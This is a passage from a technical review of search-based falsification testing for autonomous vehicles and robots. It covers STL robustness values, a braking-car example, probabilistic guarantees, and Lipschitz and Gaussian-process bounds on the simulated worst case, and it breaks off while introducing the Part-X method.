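# Guarantees from search-based safety testing of autonomous systems when the environment and the simulator are uncertain

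## Search-based testing and what a guarantee from it can say

Search-based testing is a method for finding failures in machines that operate without a human at the controls, such as driverless cars, aircraft autopilots and robots. Engineers simulate the machine and its surroundings, describing the surroundings with a short list of numbers, such as the positions of obstacles and the speeds of other cars. An optimisation algorithm then varies those numbers to bring the simulated machine as close as possible to breaking a safety requirement. Researchers also call the method falsification, because a single failed test disproves the claim that the machine always meets the requirement.

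The main alternative to search-based testing is mathematical proof, which requires a system whose internal workings an engineer can write down and reason about. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) separates white-box methods, which use knowledge of those internal workings, from black-box methods, which only feed inputs to the system and record its outputs. ("Cyber-physical" means that software controls something physical.) White-box methods can prove that no failure exists, but they have to consider every possible execution and often can't handle large systems, whereas black-box methods work on almost any system an engineer can simulate.

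Search-based testing gives up certainty. Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *PART-X*, call the usual search methods "best-effort" and name the lack of any guarantee after a finite number of tests as a major obstacle to using them in certification. Even if an engineer runs ten thousand simulated tests and sees no crash, the search has skipped almost every possible situation, and the simulator differs from the real vehicle. A meaningful guarantee has to quantify both shortfalls.

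### Configurations, requirements and robustness values

A test set-up has a controller (the software being tested), a simulator in which the controller drives a model of the vehicle, and an environment configuration d, a list of numbers that specifies one test. The engineer chooses the set D of configurations for the tests to cover. In *Formal Verification of Safety Critical Autonomous Systems via Bayesian Optimization*, Akella, Rosolia and colleagues (2020) worked with a Segway, a self-balancing two-wheeled robot. Their d had five numbers: two for the first goal cell on a five-by-five grid, two for the second goal cell, and one for the time, between 0 and 10 seconds, when the robot switched from the first goal to the second. The robot's tilt had to stay below 0.7 radians (about 40 degrees) for the whole run.

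Because an optimiser cannot work with a requirement in English, testers usually write it in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. The smallest STL statements have the form f(x(t)) ≥ 0, where x(t) is the system's state at time t and f is a function of that state. For the Segway, f is 0.7 minus the size of the tilt angle. Larger statements combine these using "not", "and", "or" and three time operators: "always" within a given window, "eventually" within a given window, and "until".

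Read in the ordinary way, an STL formula is true or false of a run. That is a poor guide for a search, since a car that stops a centimetre short of a wall gets the same verdict as one that stops forty metres short. Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, proposed a graded reading, and Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, restated it for STL as a few rules that turn a formula and a run into one number, the robustness value:

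- a statement f(x(t)) ≥ 0 gets the value f(x(t));
- "not" flips the sign;
- "and" takes the smaller of two values, "or" the larger;
- "always" takes the lowest value in its time window, "eventually" the highest.

A run's score is positive if it meets the requirement and negative if it breaks it, and the size of the score is the margin. One requirement in the survey by Corso and colleagues is that two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. When they are 450 feet apart horizontally and 180 feet apart vertically, the horizontal separation scores −50 and the vertical separation scores +80. Either separation is enough to meet the requirement, so that moment gets the larger score, +80. The score for the whole flight is the lowest score at any moment.

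The margin has a second use, which most guarantees in this field depend on. By a theorem that Donzé and Maler take from Fainekos and Pappas, if a run has robustness value r > 0, then every other run whose scored quantities stay closer than r to those of the first, at every moment, also meets the requirement. An engineer can therefore use a simulated run with a large margin to draw conclusions about a real run that stays close to it at every moment. Even a short delay can break this condition, because it can change a signal's value at a given instant by a large amount. For example, a signal that rises just before its deadline can have the same robustness value as one that rises early and stays high, but a slight delay is enough to make the first one fail.

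### Testing as minimisation, and the trouble with finding nothing

Write ρ̂(d) for the robustness value of the simulated run in configuration d. The simulated worst case is the lowest value anywhere in D:

h* = min over d in D of ρ̂(d).

The requirement holds everywhere in the simulator if h* is positive and fails somewhere in it if h* is negative. Falsification means searching for the d that attains h*, to try to push ρ̂(d) below zero.

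The optimisers are general-purpose. Simulated annealing moves randomly through D. It accepts every step that lowers the robustness value and sometimes accepts one that raises it, with a probability that shrinks as the increase grows, so it can climb out of a shallow dip. Genetic algorithms keep a population of configurations, discard the harmless ones, and create new ones by mixing and perturbing the dangerous ones. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the tests so far and uses its predictions and uncertainties to choose the next test, which is useful when each simulation takes a lot of computation. All of these methods need a way to escape local dips, because the nested minima and maxima in the robustness value make it jagged. The robustness value can also be flat. In *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026) had no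 success with two requirements on a car's gear changes. They attribute this to the gear being a whole number, which leaves the robustness value on a plateau with no slope for the search to follow.

A failure found by search proves that the system can violate the requirement in the simulator, since anyone can replay the configuration and see the violation. It doesn't prove that the real vehicle would fail there too, or show how many other failures exist. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification methods tend to converge on one failure, such as the most likely or most severe, and leave the rest of the space unexplored.

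A search that finds no failure does not settle whether one exists. The best evidence is a benchmark on which the failure is easy to describe. The model is a car with an automatic transmission, the inputs are throttle and brake over time, and the requirement is that the speed stay below 120 for the first 20 seconds. The robustness value is 120 minus the top speed in that window. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues show two inputs. Full throttle for the first three of seven control points and none afterwards gives a top speed of 119.6 and a value of +0.42, a near miss. Full throttle throughout, with no braking, gives −0.21 and so breaks the requirement.

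*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of a yearly competition in which each tool gets ten attempts per requirement and at most 1,500 simulations per attempt. In the version of this benchmark with step-shaped inputs, uniform random testing did not find the violation in any of its ten attempts. Neither did ATheNA, which uses simulated annealing, even though its developers had given it a hand-written hint to favour high throttle and low brake. The Bayesian optimisation entry succeeded in five of ten attempts, but it had to share its 1,500 simulations among all the requirements on the same car. CRLFal, which uses reinforcement learning, succeeded every time, after about 31 simulations on average. GLLMPro, which uses a large language model to propose inputs, succeeded every time on the first simulation.

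An engineer using only the annealing tool would have found no violation in ten attempts, even though the car breaks the requirement at full throttle. Using several tools does not help much either. No tool entered in the 2026 competition found a violation of the steam-condenser requirement, which demands that a pressure stay within a narrow band. But in the 2025 results that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues reproduce, FReaK, a tool that did not enter in 2026, found a violation in each of its ten attempts, after an average of 45.1 simulations.

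### A braking car

A small example, simple enough to solve by hand, has both shortfalls in it. A car travels at speed v towards a stationary obstacle at distance s. The controller takes half a second to react, during which the car covers 0.5v metres, and then brakes at a constant deceleration a, which takes another v²/(2a) metres. The requirement is that the gap to the obstacle always stay positive. The gap is smallest when the car has come to rest, so the robustness value, in metres, is

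ρ = s − 0.5v − v²/(2a).

Let D contain all speeds from 10 to 20 m/s and all distances from 40 to 60 m, and let the simulator use a = 8 m/s². Higher speed always lowers the value and greater distance always raises it, so the worst configuration is the corner v = 20, s = 40. There the car travels 10 m during the reaction time and 25 m while braking. It stops with 5 m to spare, so the simulated worst case is h* = 5 m.

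The margin shrinks if the real brakes are weaker than the simulated ones. At a real deceleration of 7 m/s², the car needs 28.57 m to brake from 20 m/s, which leaves a margin of 1.43 m. At 6 m/s² it needs 33.33 m, so the formula gives a margin of −3.33 m and the car hits the obstacle. The margin is zero at 6.67 m/s². The theorem on margins is consistent with these results. At 7 m/s² the real gap differs from the simulated gap by at most 3.57 m, which is less than the 5 m margin, so the car that passes in simulation also passes in reality. At 6 m/s² the difference reaches 8.33 m, so the theorem does not guarantee that the real car stops in time.

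That calculation assumed that the true worst case was known, but a search might never visit the corner. Say the most dangerous configuration it tried was v = 19, s = 42, where the simulated margin is 9.94 m. An engineer who knows that the simulator gap (the bound on how far simulated and real behaviour can differ) is 8.33 m subtracts it from 9.94 m, gets 1.6 m and passes the car. The gap and the subtraction are both correct, but the car still crashes at the corner, because the lowest simulated margin in D is 5 m and the search only found 9.94 m. A guarantee therefore needs both the simulator gap and a worst-case margin that is not overestimated.

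### Four things a guarantee can claim

"The car is safe over D" can mean several things, and papers that use similar words often prove different ones.

The strictest guarantee bounds the worst case over D: the robustness value is at least some number c for every configuration in D, however rare. For the simulated braking car, this holds with c = 5 m.

We can seldom make such a definite statement about a real vehicle, because the same configuration does not always produce the same outcome. In *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019) simulated an underwater vehicle with realistic currents and a navigation system that drifts. Three runs of one scenario ended differently: the vehicle completed its mission safely in the first, stayed safe but did not complete the mission in the second, and completed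 the mission but broke a safety constraint in the third. They then generated 40,000 scenarios by varying five parameters and ran each one ten times. The probability of success changed gradually between 0 and 1 with the position of a forbidden area, with no sharp boundary between pass and fail.

The second kind of claim therefore gives a success probability for each configuration. Let w stand for everything random in a real run and ρ(d, w) for the real robustness value. The claim is that, for every d in D, the probability over w that ρ(d, w) ≥ 0 is at least p. Akella and colleagues state their Segway result in this form, with p = 0.95. For the braking car, suppose that one run in twenty is on a wet road, where the car decelerates at 6 m/s², and that it decelerates at 8 m/s² in the rest. The car then passes with probability 0.95 at v = 20 and s = 40, and always passes at v = 10 and s = 60.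 The claim with p = 0.95 is true of both configurations, and p can be no higher than the success probability of the worst one.

A failure probability also averages over configurations. It is the chance that a run fails when d and w are drawn from a stated distribution, for example of traffic situations. Corso and colleagues argue that this is the quantity that matters for acceptance and certification, since many systems cannot avoid every failure. But because it is an average, a failure probability of one in a thousand is compatible with a rare configuration in which the car crashes every time.

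Finally, the failure volume is the fraction of D's volume in which the requirement fails, and it requires no traffic statistics. For the braking car with a real deceleration of 6 m/s² on every run, the failing configurations fill a thin sliver near the corner, with speeds above 19.1 m/s and distances below 43.3 m. The sliver takes up 0.73% of D, so a hundred tests drawn uniformly at random from D would all miss it with probability 0.48.

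Failure volume equals failure probability only if every part of D is equally likely, which is rare in traffic. Suppose two fleets use this car with the same weak brakes, so the failure volume is 0.73% for both. The first fleet never drives faster than 19 m/s, and its failure probability is zero. The second always approaches at 20 m/s, with distances spread evenly between 40 and 60 m, and it crashes in one approach out of six. Reading 0.73% as a crash rate would overstate the risk for the first fleet and understate it for the second.

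### Probability and confidence

Many guarantees include a second percentage, the confidence, which describes the test procedure rather than the car. It is how often the procedure would produce a correct bound on the car's failure probability if it were repeated with fresh random tests.

Suppose N independent tests, drawn from the stated distribution, all pass. If the true failure probability were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99 to the power N, which drops below 5% at N = 299. After 299 clean tests, the engineer can therefore claim a failure probability below 1% with 95% confidence. The remaining 5% allows for the possibility that the car is worse than claimed and passed by luck. Raising the confidence to 99% takes 459 clean tests, while lowering the bound on the failure probability to 0.1% at 95% confidence takes 2,995.

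Corso and colleagues give a general-purpose formula for the same situation, Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the chance of being wrong by 2·exp(−2Np²) for N tests and a claimed failure probability p. With p = 1% and 95% confidence, it requires 18,445 tests without a failure. It requires more tests for the same car and the same claim because the inequality is much looser when no test fails. They also mention a Bayesian method, which starts from a prior belief about the failure probability and updates it with each test. A "95%" from that method is a degree of belief that depends on the prior.

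This arithmetic does not apply to tests that an optimiser picks, because each test depends on the results of earlier ones, so the tests are not independent draws from a distribution of situations. Three hundred search tests without a failure may be far better evidence than three hundred random ones, or worse if the search got stuck in a harmless region, but the formula gives the same result in both cases.

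Distinguishing probability from confidence helps in interpreting small validation experiments. After computing their 95% success probability, Akella and colleagues ran the real Segway seven times in the worst configuration the search had found, and it stayed within the tilt limit each time. This result is consistent with that figure, but a robot with a success probability of only 0.65 would also pass seven times in a row about one time in twenty. At 95% confidence, the seven runs rule out only success probabilities below roughly 0.65 in that configuration, so support for the 0.95 figure must come from other measurements and the theorem.

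### For each configuration, or for all at once

Two sentences that look alike can be worlds apart:

- for every configuration in D, the real system passes with probability at least 0.95;
- with probability at least 0.95, the real system passes in every configuration in D.

If 100 configurations each pass with probability 0.95, independently of one another, the probability that all 100 pass is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%.

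The failures may not be independent. They could all have a single cause, such as a road that stays wet all day and defeats the brakes in every configuration. The 100 configurations would then pass or fail together, and the chance that all pass would be the full 95%. At the other extreme, twenty configurations could each fail under a different 5% of conditions, with no overlap. Those failures would cover all conditions, so some configuration would always fail and the chance that all pass would be zero. An engineer who knows only the first sentence therefore can't conclude anything about the second.

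A guarantee for all configurations at once can be obtained from a stronger guarantee for each one. The probability of at least one failure is never larger than the sum of the individual failure probabilities, so for 100 configurations, a success probability of 99.95% each gives at least 95% for all of them at once, whether or not the failures are independent. This sum is useless for a set D with a continuous range of speeds and distances, because D contains infinitely many configurations. An additional argument then has to connect neighbouring configurations.

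Which sentence an engineer needs depends on the use. The first is enough for a passenger about to make one trip in one situation. The second is for someone who wants to know whether a single set of conditions, such as today's weather or a particular worn brake disc, could expose a failure anywhere in D.

The proof by Akella and colleagues moves from the first kind of bound to the second without justification. Their definition of an accurate simulator is of the first kind, requiring the real run for each configuration to stay within a distance ε of the simulated run with probability at least 1 − λ. The proof then takes the lowest real robustness value over all of D under the same random disturbance, and bounds the largest deviation over all of D by ε, again with probability 1 − λ. That bound is of the second kind and does not follow from the definition. Neither does the proof's intermediate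 claim that the real worst case over all of D is non-negative with probability 1 − λ. The theorem as they word it, with a success probability for each configuration, is still correct, because the argument works for one configuration at a time. The simulated value at d is at least h*, and the definition limits how far the real value at that same d can fall below the simulated one.

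## Bounding the worst case inside the simulator

In the braking-car example, the lowest margin the search found was 9.94 m, but the simulated worst case h* was 5 m. To rule out that kind of error, an engineer needs a lower bound on h* that can be computed from a finite number of runs.

Test results alone can't provide that number. Suppose a simulator passes a thousand tests. A second simulator could return the same thousand values and still have a failure at an untested configuration, and no analysis of the results could tell the two apart. Picking tests at random doesn't solve this, because the failing region could be so narrow that random tests almost never land in it. Every bound on h* therefore rests on an assumption about how much the robustness value can change between neighbouring configurations.

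### A grid with a known slope

The simplest assumption of this kind is that the robustness value has a Lipschitz constant L, meaning that it differs between any two configurations by at most L times the distance between them. When the inputs have different units, it is easier to set a separate constant for each input.

In the simulated braking car, the robustness value is s − 0.5v − v²/16. Each extra metre of distance raises it by 1 m, and extra speed lowers it at a rate of 0.5 + v/8, which reaches 3 m per m/s at the top speed of 20 m/s. If we divide D into 100 equal cells, ten along each axis, and run one test at the centre of each, every configuration lies within 0.5 m/s and 1 m of a tested centre. Its value is therefore at most 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2.5 m below the value at that centre. The lowest value at any centre is 7.48 m, at v = 19.5 and s = 41, so the simulated worst case is at least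 4.98 m. Its exact value is 5 m.

This bound involves no probability, but its accuracy depends on the slope limits. Suppose the engineer sets the limit for speed from measurements near 10 m/s, where the slope is only 1.75. The same grid then gives a worst case of 5.61 m, which is too high. A careful engineer would notice the error, because the value drops by 2.88 m between the tests at 18.5 and 19.5 m/s, more than a slope of 1.75 allows. But a steep stretch that fits between two tests would not show up in the results. Doubling both limits to be safe lowers the certified value to 2.48 m, which is a valid bound but gives up half the margin.

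### What the grid costs with more inputs

The braking car is unusually easy because a single run is enough to show that it is safe throughout D. A run in the middle of D, at v = 15 and s = 50, gives 28.44 m, and the value can drop by at most 25 m elsewhere in D, so the worst case is at least 3.44 m. Systems with more inputs can need far more runs. Suppose each of m inputs is scaled to run from 0 to 1, and L limits the change in robustness value per unit of change in the input that moves furthest. Getting within a tolerance α of the true worst case then takes a grid with L/(2α) cells along each axis, or (L/(2α))^m cells in total, with one run per cell. With five inputs, as many as the Segway's configuration had, and a tolerance of 0.1, L = 1 requires 3,125 runs. L = 10 requires 312.5 million, which would take almost ten years at one second per run.

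No other arrangement of tests can improve on this in the worst case. With fewer than 3,125 runs, at least one cell contains no test. If every test returns the same value, that cell could contain an undetected dip of depth 0.1 that stays within the slope limit.

Most robustness values are not flat, though, and that helps a lot. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, worked out how many runs it takes to certify the optimum of a particular function, a question that had been open in more than one dimension since 1991. Rewritten for a minimum, their answer is that the best possible number of runs is proportional, up to a logarithmic factor, to the integral over D of

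1 / (ρ̂(d) − h* + α)^m.

Configurations with robustness values close to the worst case contribute far more to this integral than those with values far above it. For five inputs and a tolerance of 0.1, the integral is 100,000 if the robustness value is constant, but only about 3.3 if the value climbs with slope 1 from a single worst corner. In the constant case, the first run already finds the lowest value, and all the remaining runs go into showing that no other configuration has a lower one.

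The algorithm that achieves this rate keeps a list of cells and works out the lowest value that the slope limit allows in each. It then splits the cell where that value is lowest and tests the centres of the pieces. It runs few tests in cells where even the steepest allowed drop would stay above the lowest value found so far. The user must still supply L, and Bachoc and colleagues suspect, based on their lower bound on the number of runs, that no certified method can adapt to an unknown L.

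### Searching with a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process replaces the single slope limit with a kernel, a function k(d, d′) that sets how closely the values at two configurations go together. In its usual form it equals 1 when the configurations are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. After n tests with results y, the model predicts the value at an untested configuration d, with a standard deviation σ(d) for the uncertainty:

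μ(d) = k(d)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

σ²(d) = k(d, d) − k(d)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(d)

k(d) is the list of kernel values between d and each tested configuration, K is the table of kernel values among the tested configurations, I is the identity matrix, and λ allows for noise in the results. With one noise-free test, the prediction at the tested configuration equals the result and the standard deviation is 0. Where the kernel value has fallen to 0.5, the prediction is half the result and the standard deviation is √0.75, or about 0.87. Far from the tested configuration, the prediction returns to 0 and the standard deviation to 1.

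*Learning Performance Bounds for Safety-Critical Systems* (Akella, Rosolia and Ames, 2021) uses this model in a search that ends with a bound. The search maximises J(d) = −ρ̂(d), which is highest where the simulated system is closest to failure. It always tests the configuration with the highest μ(d) + βσ(d). This upper-confidence rule favours configurations that look dangerous or where the model's predictions are uncertain.

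The width factor β has to be large enough for the band μ ± βσ to contain J over all of D and after every test. The search uses a formula that Chowdhury and Gopalan proved to be sufficient with probability at least 1 − δ. At test number i it is

β = B + R √( 2 ln( √det((1 + 2/i)I + K) / δ ) ).

B is an upper limit on the norm of J, which measures how large and how wiggly J is. R limits the noise in a single result. The determinant grows with each test, and grows more when the tests are far apart. The probability 1 − δ concerns only the noise, as Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*; J is fixed but unknown. Unlike the counting arguments for random tests, the formula also holds when each test depends on earlier results.

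If the band holds, the true maximum J* is at most μ + βσ at the configuration the search tested, because that configuration had the highest upper edge. The band also means that J at that configuration is at least μ − βσ. The difference between J* and J there, called the regret, is therefore at most 2βσ.

It remains to show that 2βσ eventually becomes small. Let γ be the most information, in the information-theoretic sense, that any n tests could yield about J. The sum of the standard deviations at the tested configurations grows no faster than √(nγ), and β grows no faster than √γ. The sum of the regret bounds therefore grows no faster than γ√n, and their average no faster than γ/√n. For suitable kernels, γ grows more slowly than √n, so the average tends to zero. The average can't fall below a tolerance α while 2βσ exceeds α at every test, so the search must eventually reach a test with 2βσ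 ≤ α. The argument doesn't show how many tests this takes, because the growth rates leave out constants.

### A search that stops with a bound

The user of the 2021 algorithm supplies B, R, δ, the tolerance α and an allowance c for noise. The algorithm then repeats four steps: compute β, test the configuration with the highest μ + βσ, check whether 2βσ is at most α, and refit the model if it isn't. When the check succeeds, the algorithm stops and returns U = y + α + c, where y is the last result. The theorem states that J* ≤ U with probability at least

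(1 − (R / (c√(2π))) exp(−c² / (2R²))) (1 − δ).

The first factor is needed because y is a noisy measurement, so the true value at the last configuration could exceed y by more than c. The second factor is the chance that the band holds. For falsification, −U is then a lower bound on the simulated worst case.

The first factor contains an error. The theorem covers all "sub-Gaussian" noise, meaning noise whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R, but the proof uses a tail formula that is only valid for normal noise. The standard formula for sub-Gaussian noise doesn't have the factor R/(c√(2π)) in front of the exponential. With c = 2R, as in the paper's test below, and δ = 0.05, using the standard formula lowers the guaranteed probability from 92% to 82%. An engineer can avoid this loss by using the highest value of μ + βσ as the bound. This value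 is at least J* whenever the band holds, so the bound is valid with probability 95%. It is also available after every test, even if the budget runs out before the search stops.

Akella and colleagues tested the algorithm on a function with a known maximum of 0.5, J = ½ sin(z₁) cos(z₂) with both inputs between 0 and 5. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 and set B = 0.25, R = 0.005, δ = 0.05, α = 0.015 and c = 0.01. In fifty independent runs, every bound was correct and fell between 0.5 and 0.53. From these results we can infer with 95% confidence that the success rate on this function is above 94%, which is higher than the 92% guaranteed by the theorem.

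They then applied it to a simulated Segway that had to reach the centre of a grid from any starting position, without its tilt exceeding 0.95 radians in 15 seconds. The algorithm certified a simulated worst case of 0.46 radians, which they later carried over to a noisier version of the system.

Because the simulator is noisy, that 0.46 bounds the average robustness value at each starting position, and individual runs can score lower. The paper caps the robustness value at 0.75 and a failing run scores below zero, so the average can be 0.46 even if 38% of the runs from some starting position fail. A bound on the average is close to a bound on every run only if the simulator is nearly deterministic.

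### The norm bound

B is the hardest of the algorithm's inputs to justify. Each kernel has a family of functions, built by adding up weighted copies of the kernel centred at different points. For a sum f = Σ aᵢ k(·, xᵢ), the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) norm is the square root of Σ aᵢaⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs. The norm is large for functions that reach high values or change quickly, and it depends heavily on the kernel. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) gives the norm of sin(2πx) between −1 and 1 as 4.5, 21.2 and 64.7 for three kernels of increasing smoothness.

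If the simulator is deterministic, R is zero and β equals B. If B is correct, the band then holds with certainty instead of 95% confidence, so the only remaining risk is choosing the wrong B.

The B in the fifty-run test was too small. A function can't exceed its norm times the square root of the kernel's largest value, a fact that *Robust Bayesian Optimisation with Unbounded Corruptions* (a 2025 paper on corrupted data) uses to bound its own target function. The 2021 paper used a Matérn kernel, which in its standard form has a largest value of 1. With that kernel, J's norm must be at least 0.5 because J reaches 0.5, and this is already twice the assumed B of 0.25. J also reaches 0.5 or −0.5 at four widely separated points, which raises the minimum possible norm to 1.01. A B of 0.25 could be valid only if the kernel were about sixteen times larger than the standard one, and the 2021 paper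 mentions no such scaling.

The Segway run has the same problem. Its B was 0.2, which with a standard kernel would keep the average robustness value below 0.2 everywhere. This contradicts the algorithm's certificate that the value is at least 0.46 everywhere.

So the fifty correct bounds are evidence that the search works well on a smooth function of two inputs, even with the wrong B, but they don't support the theorem, because its premise was false in all fifty runs. A correct B would also have made the search longer. Ignoring the noise term, the search can stop once σ at the tested configuration falls to 0.03 if B is 0.25, but σ must fall to about 0.007 if B is 1.01.

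Most of the literature on this difficulty comes from engineers who tune real machines. In safe Bayesian optimisation, they search for the best controller settings on a physical robot, and the search must never try a setting that scores below a safety threshold. The best-known method, SafeOpt, uses the same kind of band to decide which settings are safe. Fiedler and colleagues found that SafeOpt implementations had replaced the formula for β with a fixed number such as 2, 3 or 4, which removes the guarantee. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one random test function. With β = 2, it tried an unsafe setting in 2,862 runs. With the correct formula and the true norm, it never did, but when the norm was set too low, at 2.5, it did so in 1,338 runs, although the formula was meant to keep such runs below 1%.

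If B is too small in falsification, the result is an invalid certificate that looks the same as a valid one. This is arguably worse than making the same mistake on a robot, where an accident would reveal it.

Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways of characterising the norm and concluded that none lets an engineer derive a numerical limit from realistic knowledge about a system. Choosing a huge B doesn't help either, because it makes the band so wide that the search gets stuck, and nobody has a feel for what counts as a "huge" norm in a given application. Their own method, LoSBO, bases its safety guarantee on a Lipschitz constant and a limit on the noise, on the grounds that an engineer can at least interpret a maximum rate of change. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, object that the Lipschitz constant is also unknown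 and about as hard to estimate as the norm. Both arguments have merit, but for falsification the Lipschitz constant seems the better choice, because a control engineer can sometimes derive one from masses, speeds and actuator limits, as with the braking car.

### Estimating the norm from data

The other response is to estimate B from the tests. With noise-free data, the obvious estimate, the norm of the model's prediction μ, is usually smaller than the true norm and never larger, because μ is the smoothest function in the family that fits the data and the true function may vary more between tests.

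In *PACSBO*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) proposed a safe search that estimates the norm as it runs. Their 2025 paper with Krishnan strengthened the guarantee. The improved method generates 1,000 random functions that fit the data so far to within the noise, computes their norms, discards some of the largest norms and uses the largest remaining one as B. With the paper's settings, the theorem gives 99% confidence that B is large enough with probability at least 90%. In a test on 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10, the estimate was too low twice.

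The theorem assumes that the norm of the real function comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random ones. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this imposes a prior on the function and that they are "essentially" in the Bayesian setting. Their test on 200 functions does little to check the assumption, because they built those functions in much the same way as the random ones. The function for a simulated car with a narrow failure region could be quite unlike any function built that way.

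Wenzel and colleagues estimate the norm without using random functions. They test the function on finer and finer grids and compute the norm of the prediction each time. Their theory gives the rate at which these norms must level off if the function is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, so they can fit a curve to the sequence and read off its limit. A second version of the method is meant to give an upper bound. For sin(2πx) with the smoothest of the three kernels, the first version gives 64.73 and the second 65.03, against a true norm of 64.69. They state that the second version always gave an upper bound in the tests, but their table contains an exception: with the roughest kernel, the estimate for the same function is 4.49873 and the true norm is 4.49880. The error is tiny, but it shows that the method doesn't guarantee an upper bound, and they describe the algorithms as "to some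 extent heuristic".

This method suits a simulator better than a robot because it needs noise-free results, which a deterministic simulator provides, and tests everywhere, which are harmless in simulation. The obstacle is the number of tests. The experiments used up to 513 points for one input and 81² = 6,561 for two, and a grid as fine as the two-input one would have about 3.5 billion points for five inputs. The logical problem from the start of this section also remains, because a dip between the points of the finest grid raises the true norm without affecting the estimate. Only the assumption that the function levels off as the theory predicts rules out such a dip.

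The noise limit R is easier to deal with. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (December 2025) replaces it with limits calculated from noise samples, which an engineer can collect by repeating one simulation many times. It still assumes that the norm is known. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (May 2026) extends the bands to other kinds of noise, but it also assumes that B is known and describes this as a common assumption in the literature.

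### Kinks and jumps

For some functions no finite B is correct. The function |x|, which has a kink at zero, has a norm of 1.53 with the roughest of the three kernels that Wenzel and colleagues used and an infinite norm with the other two. Robustness values have such a kink wherever a different quantity becomes the minimum or maximum. The Matérn kernel in the fifty-run test was much smoother than any of those three, so a robustness value with a kink would have an infinite norm with that kernel too.

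The 2021 paper wrongly concludes that J lies in its kernel's family of functions because the kernel is universal. Universal means only that functions in the family can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function, and a close approximation to a kinked function can have an enormous norm. Fiedler and colleagues warn about this difference between approximating a function and containing it. They add that even a kernel of the right type can exclude the function if its length scale, the distance over which values stay similar, is wrong.

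Jumps, which are common close to failures, rule out a Lipschitz constant, whereas kinks do not. A controller that brakes or swerves depending on whether an obstacle is closer than some threshold can produce very different runs from almost identical configurations. Instability has a similar effect. Tokmak and colleagues describe a system whose distance from its resting point changes by a factor a at each step. Over 100,000 steps, that distance shrinks almost to nothing if a = 0.9999 but grows about 22,000-fold if a = 1.0001.

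They expect such behaviour, and hence large norms, precisely in the unsafe regions. Their search therefore estimates a separate norm for the neighbourhood of the settings already tried, which there is reason to think are safe. A falsification search can't do the same because it is looking for the unsafe regions. An engineer who knows where the controller switches can split D along those boundaries and bound each part separately. If the switching points are unknown, a bound that assumes a smooth robustness value excludes some of the most likely failures by assumption.

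### Searches that converge without a bound

Many search methods have been proven to converge, but this is much weaker than a guarantee about the result after a fixed number of tests. The 2020 Segway study by Akella and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation with a different rule, expected improvement, which tests wherever the model predicts the largest average gain over the best result so far. The method converges in expectation, meaning that the average gap between the best value found and the true optimum tends to zero as the number of tests grows. The proof does not bound the gap after 300 tests on a particular robot.

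The search ran for 300 iterations and had settled at 0.225 radians by about the 125th. Akella and colleagues then assumed that this was the true worst case. That assumption is open to doubt because there are 625 possible pairs of first and second goals (25 of each), and with one test per iteration the search skipped at least 325 of them. The conclusion about the real Segway needs a simulated worst case of at least 0.125 radians, so a single untested pair with a value more than 0.1 radians below the search's result would undermine it. The lack of improvement after iteration 125 is encouraging, but it could also mean that the search had stopped exploring.

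Convergence alone is too weak a guarantee to certify a car, because even uniform random testing converges, in the sense that it will eventually sample every region with nonzero volume.

Genetic algorithms and simulated annealing don't produce a bound either, because they return results only for the configurations they tested, not for the rest of D. The same is true of searches that use large language models. LLM-Falsifier, the tool that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues presented in 2026, gives a language model the requirement, the names of the inputs and outputs, the ten most recent tests and the moment in each run when the margin was smallest, and the model proposes the next input. On 14 of 21 benchmark requirements, the tool did at least as well as the best entry in the 2025 competition. On six of them, it found a violation on the first simulation in all ten attempts. A language model can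 infer from the names "throttle" and "speed" that full throttle is worth trying, whereas a numerical optimiser has no information to guide its first test.

When LLM-Falsifier finds no violation, that is no stronger evidence of safety than when an older tool finds none. On four requirements, including the two on gear changes and the one on the steam condenser, it found no violation in ten attempts of up to 100 simulations each, while FReaK found one in every attempt. On a fifth requirement, for a neural-network controller, LLM-Falsifier found a violation in one of ten attempts, while uniform random testing found one in all ten, after an average of 38.6 simulations.

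An engineer with a trustworthy slope limit can still use such a search to bound the worst case, by calculating how low the robustness value could fall between tests. The bound will usually be loose, because these searches concentrate their tests in regions that look dangerous and leave wide gaps elsewhere. Without a slope limit or a norm bound, the engineer can make only a weaker claim, such as the limit on the failure volume that Part-X estimates.

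## Bounding how much the search may have missed

An engineer who can't justify a slope limit or a norm bound can still try to bound how much of D the search has missed. The resulting claim is about the simulator's failure volume or failure probability instead of its worst case, so it doesn't rule out a small region of failures, however severe.

### Sorting boxes into safe and failing

Part-X, the method of Pedrielli and colleagues, divides D into boxes and tries to label each one as satisfying or violating the requirement. It starts with D as a single box and runs two groups of tests. The first follows a Latin hypercube design, a randomised pattern that spreads the tests evenly along every input. The second follows expected improvement, the search rule from the 2020 Segway study. Part-X then fits a Gaussian process to the tests in the box, with prediction μ and standard deviation σ.

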